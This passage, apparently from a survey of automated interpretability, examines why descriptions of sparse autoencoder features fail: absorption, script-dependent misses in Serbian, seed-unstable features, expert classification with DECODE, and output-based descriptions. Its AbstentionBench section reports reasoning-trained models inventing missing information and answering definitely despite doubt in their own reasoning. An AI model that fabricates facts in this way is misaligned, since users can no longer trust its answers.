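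To measure absorption in real SAEs, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main first-letter features were inactive. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

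Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several features together absorb the main feature or where the main feature is only weakly active. It also covers only spelling and doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information to a later token.

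An explainer can't discover such a gap from activating examples. "Short" never appears in them as an active token, but a few dozen snippets would leave out many S words anyway. The natural description is "words that start with S", but someone who used the feature to detect such words would unknowingly miss some of them.

Tian and colleagues looked for missing activations of any kind. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples and asked for ten new texts with the same properties, then recorded how many of the ten activated the feature. They applied this to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

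To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for genuine activating examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from bad imitations. The 6% may be too low for the dictionary as a whole, because the method excluded features that were too rare or that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which left only about a fifth of the sample.

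### The same sentence in Serbian

A gap in a description can also cover a whole language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other without loss, so a sentence can appear in both scripts with the same wording and meaning.

Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations. Each sentence had one English, one Russian and two Serbian versions, plus a paraphrase of each version, which native speakers checked. The subject model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite had written the feature descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia.

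Karne first looked for features that seem to respond to meaning. To qualify, a feature had to be active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which share neither language, script nor wording. Another language model then removed features whose descriptions were about the form of the text. For every remaining pair of a feature and a sentence, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on the other versions. The miss rate for a version is

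miss rate = pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version / all pairs

These are the rates for features with descriptions by Claude Sonnet:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

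At layer 53, the rate averaged 30.1% across the two Serbian scripts, about four times the English rate. The features also missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at that layer, but missed the two about equally often at layer 16. Smaller versions of Gemma 3 showed the same ordering and a similar difference between the scripts.

A feature in layer 40 described as "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Another feature, in layer 53 and described as "political leaders", was not active on the Cyrillic Serbian version of a sentence about advice to developing countries. Users can't tell from these descriptions that the features are less reliable in Serbian.

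The comparison with English somewhat overstates the difference, because Karne selected features that were active on the English original, and an English paraphrase is closer to that original than a Serbian translation is. The comparison between the scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to select features. A miss also means only that the feature was inactive on the last token of the sentence, so it may have been active earlier. A more general feature may also have replaced it, in which case the model would not have lost the meaning.

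The order of the miss rates fits how much text the model probably saw in each language and script during training. In recent web crawls, English accounts for 40–45% of pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, with more Serbian in Latin script than in Cyrillic. This is only a correlation, and Karne did not have the model's training data.

The choice of explainer made almost no difference, since the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was 1.36 with Gemini's descriptions. The results also did not change noticeably when Karne kept the features whose descriptions were about form. The failure therefore seems to come from the features, and the main fault of the descriptions is that they omit it. Karne suggests drawing activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond differently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea.

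Some features respond to the same concept in more than one language. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and the layer 18 coffee feature was active on German and Japanese texts. These checks don't measure how often a feature fails to activate on relevant text.

### Bad descriptions and bad features

To find out whether a description or its feature is at fault, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores, which fail in different combinations:

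- Clarity tests whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness tests whether natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than natural texts that don't.
- Purity tests whether the strongest activations are reserved for texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

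Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated as |2 × AUROC − 1|, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates each natural text as clearly expressing the concept, partly expressing it or not expressing it, and the researchers discard the partial cases. Purity is the average precision, which is calculated by going down the list of texts from the strongest activation and averaging the share so far that contain the concept, so an unrelated text near the top lowers it a lot.

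If R₀ is the share of outputs about the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any of the activation levels tried, then

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

For example, raising the share from 10% to 40% gives 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33.

The researchers illustrate how to read the activation scores with four features:

| Feature | Problem | What is low |
|---|---|---|
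| 128 | it responds to having something "under someone's belt", but the description is "belt" | clarity |
| 1776 | it responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words | clarity, purity |
| 7657 | the description names the main concept, but the feature has others | purity |
| 10647 | the description is too broad | responsiveness, purity |

Feature 128 has a clear pattern, but its description is bad. Texts about belts mostly don't activate it, so clarity is low. But the natural texts that do activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. Feature 7657 has high clarity but low responsiveness and purity, because the feature is polysemantic and its description, though accurate, covers only part of what activates it.

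Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with the profile of feature 128, and they conclude that SAE features are often too specific for their descriptions. A comparison on 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B supports this. Neuronpedia's descriptions for a 16,000-feature SAE had an average clarity of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for the researchers' own. Purity rose from 0.60 to 0.69, while faithfulness was 0.17 for both sets. The SAE was the same, so better wording must account for the higher clarity and purity. However, the researchers had tuned their prompt on the same layer using FADE, which gave their descriptions an advantage.

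The four scores don't always separate the two kinds of fault. A feature that skips arbitrary words would probably have scores like feature 128's even with the right description, because many new texts written from that description wouldn't activate it. Tian's method can help because it generates texts from the examples. If those texts activate the feature and texts written from the description don't, the fault is in the description. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments. Some of the automatic descriptions were too general, and adding a description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

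### Looking for counterexamples

Like "the word 'stop'", the description "belt" would usually pass a test with random non-activating texts, but a sentence about someone buckling a belt would refute it. The pipeline in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses similarity to find such close negatives, which are non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones, and tests the description on them. This mainly helps with descriptions that are too broad, which the paper identifies as a common failing. Close negatives can't reveal that a description is too narrow, because that error appears only in activating texts that the description doesn't fit.

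Templeton's team worked in a similar way by hand, choosing each text to separate two plausible descriptions of a feature. The feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in English directions, which ruled out a general detector of typos. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The team settled on "errors in code" but suspected that other features cover other kinds of errors.

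Descriptions that name abstract concepts especially need testing. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a feature that seems to respond to reasoning may instead respond to cues that usually accompany it. They insert tokens into text to see whether these alone activate the feature, and use a language model to help search for counterexamples.

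*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every description as a hypothesis. It counts a few selected activating examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, the description must also withstand close negatives and counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones. By that standard, an untested description that an explainer wrote from top examples has only weak support.

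### When a better description exists

When a feature has a pattern, counterexamples help improve its description. For example, "belt" can become "having something under one's belt", and "references to coffee" can become "words containing 'coff'". The new description should predict activations on unseen text better than the old one. When a feature's examples share nothing, a counterexample can still refute the description, but the next description will be no better.

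The two cases also mislead users differently. Someone who searches a catalogue for coffee and finds the "coff" feature has a feature that is active on coffee, and can discover that it is also active on "coffin" by trying a few sentences. If the explainer invented the topic, the user finds a feature with no particular connection to it.

As with the food feature, a low first score doesn't show which case applies. Absorption is harder to correct than loose wording, because no short sentence can list every word the feature skips. "Words that start with S, with some exceptions" would still be more accurate than the usual description and more useful than no description.

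## Features with no clear pattern: kinds, numbers and what gets written about them

When a reader can't name anything that a few dozen activating examples share, the feature may have no pattern, or it may respond to several different things or to one thing that the examples don't show. Readers can rarely tell which from the feature's description.

### Why examples can look unrelated

An SAE feature always follows an exact rule, because its activation is a fixed function of the subject model's activity. When researchers call a feature noise, they mean the rule doesn't correspond to anything a person could recognise in the text. The SAE's loss doesn't prevent such features.

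A polysemantic feature has several patterns, so its examples show a mixture of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the explainer's description mentions only Socrates. If the scorer then uses only random text, the sample will probably contain neither subject, and the description will seem perfect.

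Delphi avoids this problem by always including activating texts, but a description that covers only part of what a feature responds to can still score well. If half of the activating texts mention Socrates and half mention Los Angeles, a scorer that accepts only the Socrates texts gets a balanced accuracy of ½ (0.5 + 1), or 0.75. That is about the median detection score for a trained SAE, so a description with a typical score may miss half of what the feature responds to. With ten equally common subjects instead of two, a description of one of them would score 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the snippets would look random to most readers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) argues that explainers struggle to describe such neurons in a single pass.

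The examples of an output feature can look unrelated because what they share is the next word. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John". It does so in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In Choi and colleagues' database, the neuron's description covers only the text that activates it and does not mention John.

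Other patterns span more text than a snippet contains. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions a person again several paragraphs after introducing them. Snippets of 32 tokens would show many names in many contexts, but never the earlier mentions that connect them.

Finally, a pattern can be present in the snippets but hard to see. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader who saw examples of all three without knowing this history could easily miss the connection.

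Every kind of unclear feature except noise has a pattern that a better explainer, or one with other kinds of evidence, might find. These kinds can all look the same in a list of snippets, so the number of unclear features in an SAE is not the number of noise features.

### How DECODE sorts features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual interface, to find out how many features have bad descriptions and whether the SAE or the explainer is at fault. Experts label some features by hand, and a classifier labels the rest. The team tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

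DECODE shows 20 activating examples for each feature, five from each quarter of the activation range. It also shows three descriptions, one each by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score for each. Llama's description was based on the same 20 examples that the experts saw. The other two came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs.

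No one knows the correct description of a feature, so Kim and colleagues use agreement between the explainers as a substitute. The idea comes from qualitative research, in which several people code the same material independently and their agreement counts as evidence of reliability. The program splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings into clusters. Every explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so a long description counts no more than a short one. The score of cluster k is

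S_k = (|E_k| − 1) / (N − 1) × (sum of the weights of its phrases)

and the consensus score of the feature is

S = (1/N) Σ S_k

N is the number of explainers, here three, and |E_k| is the number of explainers with a phrase in the cluster. The fraction is 0 if only one explainer has a phrase in the cluster, ½ if two do and 1 if all three do.

Suppose two explainers each write one phrase about missing things, and the third writes one phrase about missing things and one about legal documents. The weights in the "missing" cluster are 1, 1 and ½, so the cluster scores 2.5. The legal phrase is alone in its cluster and scores 0, so the consensus is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the third explainer had written only about legal documents, the "missing" cluster would score ½ × 2 = 1, and the consensus would be 0.33.

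A description can have high consensus and still be wrong. For example, three explainers would agree perfectly if they all fell back on "words in formal contexts". Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers can share biases, so they also show the scores.

The experts assign each feature to one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | the descriptions match the pattern in the examples | nothing |
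| Missed syntax | the explainers overlooked a pattern on the surface of the text, such as a shared piece of a word | the explainer |
| Missed context | the explainers overlooked a shared topic, domain or tone | the explainer |
| Incoherent splitting | two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | the SAE |
| Noisy activation | the examples are mixed and have no coherent pattern | the SAE |

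Experts can see incoherent splitting only by comparing two features. Feature 13143 is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates feature 13256. Each feature's description was accurate, and one of the experts noticed the problem only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

The experts therefore start with pairs of features whose decoder directions are similar. They then judge whether the descriptions of the remaining features fit, and decide what went wrong with the descriptions that don't. At each stage, DECODE suggests typical features first and ambiguous ones later, and the classifier learns from the experts' answers.

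### What the three experts found

Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each worked through the stages in about two hours. The table gives the final number of features in each category and, in brackets, the number the expert labelled by hand.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
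| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

At the end of all three sessions, 43% to 46% of the features were classified as noisy activation and 45% to 51% as well-explained. Only 5% to 9% were failures caused by the explainers. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE, rather than better prompts, would help with most of the failures.

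That conclusion depends heavily on the classifier. Each expert personally labelled at most 25 features as noisy, and the classifier or DECODE's other automatic rules added more than 7,000. The classifier uses only eleven numbers that summarise a feature's scores, consensus and activations, not the examples themselves. A feature with a real pattern that all three explainers missed would also tend to have low scores and little consensus, so the classifier could easily label it as noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when different faults produce similar numbers, and that polysemantic features and output features may deserve a category of their own. The 43% to 46% is therefore a better estimate of how many features are unclear than of how many are noise.

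To check the labels, the team built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the researchers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features independently, then the researcher read the model's reasons and decided the final labels. The set therefore reflects one person's judgement, and it contains many hard cases because DECODE is designed to send ambiguous features to experts.

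The measure is macro-F1. For a category whose labels have precision P and recall R, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the labels that the automatic steps added scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Kim and colleagues consider these scores good enough to identify the most common kind of failure but not to diagnose individual features. Even the claim about the most common kind is uncertain, because the three classifiers used the same eleven numbers and might share an error.

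The experts also disagreed with each other, mainly about how strict to be when choosing between "well-explained" and "noisy". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.48 and 0.66. Whether a set of examples has a pattern therefore depends partly on how many exceptions the reader will accept. This makes DECODE's figure hard to compare with the 77.5% that Meng and colleagues found, as do the different model and much larger dictionary in their study.

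### Screening by score alone

Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a version of DECODE that replaced human judgement with fixed cut-offs on the scores. This version correctly labelled only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and mislabelled 58% as well-explained. The three experts' sessions, including the automatic labels, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the fixed cut-offs.

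Part of the difference comes from a lenient cut-off. A feature counted as well-explained if its average score was above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5. A higher cut-off should pass fewer noisy features but reject more good descriptions. This particular filter failed badly on hard cases, but a pipeline with a stricter one might do better.

The experts made little use of the scores. One ignored them, believing that they reflected how ambiguous the examples were rather than how good the description was. Another said the scores had little influence. The third used them to confirm decisions but never changed a judgement, even when a score was below chance.

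### Features that depend on the random seed

Retraining an SAE is a way to look for noise without reading examples. If a feature reflects something in the subject model, another SAE trained on the same data should find it too.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. The data and its order were always the same, and only the random starting values differed. The researchers took one SAE as a reference and searched the other 95 for counterparts of its features. Two features match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the reappearance rate of feature i is

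p_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

They call a feature stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable and stable features got different descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the description alone with 88% accuracy.

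Stable features also had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many of them had a perfect score. But many unstable features have a pattern that an explainer can name, such as a fragment of a word. The study therefore does not show that features without a clear pattern are the ones that fail to reappear in another training run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features are not simply noise. The individual directions differ from one SAE to the next, but together they cover much the same part of the subject model's space. For example, if several concepts lie in a plane, two SAEs can learn different axes for that plane, so that no axis in one matches an axis in the other.

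The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all unstable features in a language model. Where it applies, the feature is an arbitrary part of a real structure, which may make its examples hard to describe.

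The share of unstable features depends heavily on the SAE's design. The results above are for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. At most 0.6% of features were unstable in the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, but its reconstructions were worse. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), however, recommend TopK for consistency in *Position*. On small artificial datasets, its learned directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for the older design. They also report an average similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained separately on a language model, and found that more consistent features had more similar descriptions. The two teams measured consistency differently and used different data, so it is unclear which design is more consistent in general.

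Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features remained stable, but the SAEs could still get high detection scores. They call this a dead-salmon test, after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the error came from testing many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. A pipeline that looks for patterns in thousands of features runs a similar risk.

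Bad descriptions of unstable features may matter little for some uses. Removing these features from the reconstruction barely affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their activating less often. But features that are hard to describe can still be important. Zhang and Wang studied more than 600 SAEs and ranked the features by dominance, the average share of the total activation on a token that comes from one feature. A language model then read each feature's description and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of the features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it, but the features that contribute most to the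 reconstruction are evidently not the easiest to describe.

### The dispute over clean neurons

Several researchers argued in the autumn of 2026 that units without a clear pattern are rare, at least among neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay in October based on many months of studying vision and language models. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

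These figures differ greatly from those of 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. One tool classed a neuron for the *Titanic* as having unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each activation. The neuron was often active just before the word "boat", so the examples made sense once Cammarata looked at what came next. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have developed as the "iy" neuron did, by coming to respond to one neighbouring idea after another.

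The 90% figure depends on choices that Cammarata discusses openly. Counting weaker activations adds loosely related topics, and someone has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata regards the figure as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as with "the word 'stop'". Tigges and colleagues also traced which other parts of the model each neuron works with. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but they say some are genuinely polysemantic.

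Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still respond to unrelated texts on different occasions, as the "John" neuron does. The finding suggests that some neurons with mixed examples have a consistent effect, and that describing only the activating text makes them look less orderly than they are.

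Critics have so far addressed other parts of the case. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Needing more neurons per token would make a model's computation harder to follow even if each neuron had a clear meaning. inneratom-ai does not test the 90% figure but promises a labelling study that will. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable neurons look depends on the texts researchers use.

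None of this directly contradicts DECODE, because neurons and SAE features are different units, and the experts in that study worked with only 20 examples and three short descriptions. But the *Titanic* and "John" neurons are good reasons to doubt that a feature is noise just because its activating text looks mixed. If Cammarata is right about neurons, most of those that a simple pipeline fails to describe have a pattern that the pipeline missed.

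### Why the explainer writes something anyway

The usual prompts and their worked cases are written as if the examples have a pattern. It is also easy to find something that unrelated snippets have in common. If a property, such as containing a preposition, applies to 95% of all snippets, the probability that 40 random snippets all have it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. For a property that applies to 10% of snippets, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Anything that a large random set shares is therefore likely to be very general, which helps to explain why so many descriptions of unclear features mention function words, formal language or varied contexts. Such a description fits the examples, but it also fits nearly all other text.

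An explainer can write a more specific description by ignoring some of the examples, as delphi's prompt allows when they are uninformative. If all text fell into 50 equally common topics, an average of about two topics would appear at least three times in 40 random snippets. An explainer that focused on one of those topics and treated the other snippets as uninformative would write a specific, confident and false description.

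Language models may also tend to infer connections that aren't there. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' answers on three tasks from psychology with those of about 100 people per task.

In one task, people and models read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, then chose a teammate from either. The proportion of good acts was the same in both sets, with 18 good and 8 bad in the larger and 9 good and 4 bad in the smaller. People chose the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, and the models 15%. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, the figures were 40% and 31%. In the last task, they read two stories in which one event may have caused another, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. The average rating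 was 4.34 for people and 5.37 for the models.

The choices between groups are weak evidence of an illusion. Twenty-six statements give a more reliable picture than 13, so a cautious participant could reasonably prefer the better-known community. The story ratings are more relevant because connecting separate events resembles an explainer's task. The models responded to evidence. When four of them read other versions of the stories, their average ratings fell to about 2.6 if the order of events counted against a connection and rose to between 6.6 and 7 if there was direct evidence for one. Their ratings were too high mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

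Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect in the community and story tasks, but their answers still favored connections more strongly than people's did. Reminding them to consider uncertainty and avoid unsupported connections also reduced the effect. Mai and colleagues did not test feature description, and they excluded answers that declined to choose or gave no rating. Their results therefore show how strongly models favor a connection when they have to answer, not how often they would decline.

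In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied that second question. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, including maths problems from which they had removed necessary information. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. They tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

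Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Model size made hardly any difference, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the 8-billion version. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often invented the missing information, and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

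Explainers face a similar situation when the snippets don't contain enough information to identify a pattern. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested are now old, and current ones may abstain more often. But these older models include GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, close relatives of the explainers that wrote many of the descriptions now in catalogues. The tested models rarely abstained on questions that had an answer. If these results carry over to feature description, an explainer's report of no pattern is worth taking seriously, but there may be no pattern even when it reports one.

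### How a description can steer the reader

A person who reads the examples can in principle correct a false description, but the description also affects what they see. In the DECODE study, one expert could not find a concept in the activating examples of feature 582. The explainers had produced the same phrase, "careful examination of records", so the expert took it as a candidate and checked the examples again. The expert rejected the description because several examples didn't fit.

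The expert got a hypothesis from the phrase after finding none in the examples. The expert then looked for mismatches, but a hurried reader might have stopped after finding a few snippets about records. If the phrase had been vaguer, there might have been no clear mismatches to find.

Another expert usually read the explainers' phrases before the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched for it, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate, but later noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well-explained. The expert reversed two other labels in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. The two experts who formed their own idea before reading the phrases did not show this bias.

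"Citation omitted" fits "missing", so the phrase may have helped the expert recognise a real pattern that was hard to see. It may also have led the expert to accept a loose match. The case study isn't enough to tell which, because the only way to judge is to reread the same examples with the phrase already in mind.

Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show examples before descriptions. Someone who searches a catalogue for a feature cannot work in that order, because they reach the feature through a description that matches what they hoped to find.

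## Other evidence that can make an unclear feature describable

When a feature's activating examples share no visible pattern, a researcher can look at how the feature affects the model's output, test it on new texts, or have a language model translate its direction into words. Each method can reveal a pattern that the examples didn't show, but it also gives an explainer another chance to find a spurious one.

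### Effects on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature whose top activating examples mention a bidding war, financial triumphs and Amazon winning a game. An explainer that saw only these examples described the feature as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context. But the tokens it promotes most are "war" in various spellings and languages. The paper explains that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" and "culture war".

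They tested two ways of describing a feature from its output. The first, VocabProj, is close to the calculation behind Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies at its last step, W_U is the matrix that produces its predictions, and w holds the tokens' scores. Computing these scores doesn't require running any text through the subject model. GPT-4o mini then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

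The second method, TokenChange, measures the effect directly by running 32 random snippets through the model, then running them again with the feature fixed at a high activation. The researchers then give GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the feature's effects through later layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these descriptions with ordinary ones. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. It fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature, so pass rates can be far below 50%. In the output test, the subject model continues phrases such as "I think that" while the researchers fix the feature at extreme values. They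 do the same with two random features, and Gemini picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Each cell of the table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. The residual stream is the list of numbers that the layers rewrite.

| Features | Activating examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three combined |
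|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | 57, 49 | 50, 57 | 45, 55 | 67, 65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward SAEs | 50, 35 | 21, 37 | 22, 40 | 56, 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | 30, 72 | 18, 64 | 21, 72 | 36, 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86, 37 | 71, 46 | 74, 44 | 86, 42 |

For the SAE features, adding output evidence to the activating examples raised the pass rate even on the input test, by 5 to 10 percentage points, so some features got better descriptions than they had from the examples alone. But a third of the descriptions still failed the input test in the best case, and almost two thirds failed for the SAEs on Llama. The researchers also call the output test fairly noisy.

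They then read both descriptions, one from activating examples and one from VocabProj, for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features and complementary for 23. For another 23, the VocabProj description was more general, and the last 13 pairs had no clear relation. One of these 13 features was described as "notable locations, organizations, or events" from its examples, and as self-reflection, purpose and generalization from its promoted tokens. Both descriptions closely resemble what explainers write for features with mixed examples, so a description that passes the tests may still be of that kind.

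Output evidence can also help with dead features, for which a pipeline has no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia and produced 1,600 texts for each, most of them random combinations of the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had identified. For 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones, at least one text activated the feature. A single token was usually enough. Many of these features can therefore be active, but one activation in 1,600 attempts is weak evidence that a description is right.

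VocabProj returns a ranked list of tokens for any direction, even a random one, so it can't show when there is nothing to describe. It also works worse in early layers. Both methods may work poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as those that track a token's position.

VocabProj uses only weights, so its evidence doesn't depend on the choice of corpus. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* applies a similar idea to neurons and tries to separate the concepts mixed in a neuron's weights. *Circuit Insights* also looks at circuits, the connections through which other parts of the model activate a feature. An explainer still has to find a pattern in the tokens or connections, which can be as mixed as the activating examples.

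### Intervention scoring

A description of a feature's effect needs its own kind of score. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next. These places are hard to recognise from the preceding text, and the feature's detection score is only 0.6. They devised intervention scoring to test descriptions of output features like this one.

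The procedure starts with 40 texts that activate the feature, each cut off at the first token where it is active. Ten go to the explainer, along with the tokens whose probability rises most when the researchers strengthen the feature. For the other 30, the subject model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer then judges how well the description fits each continuation:

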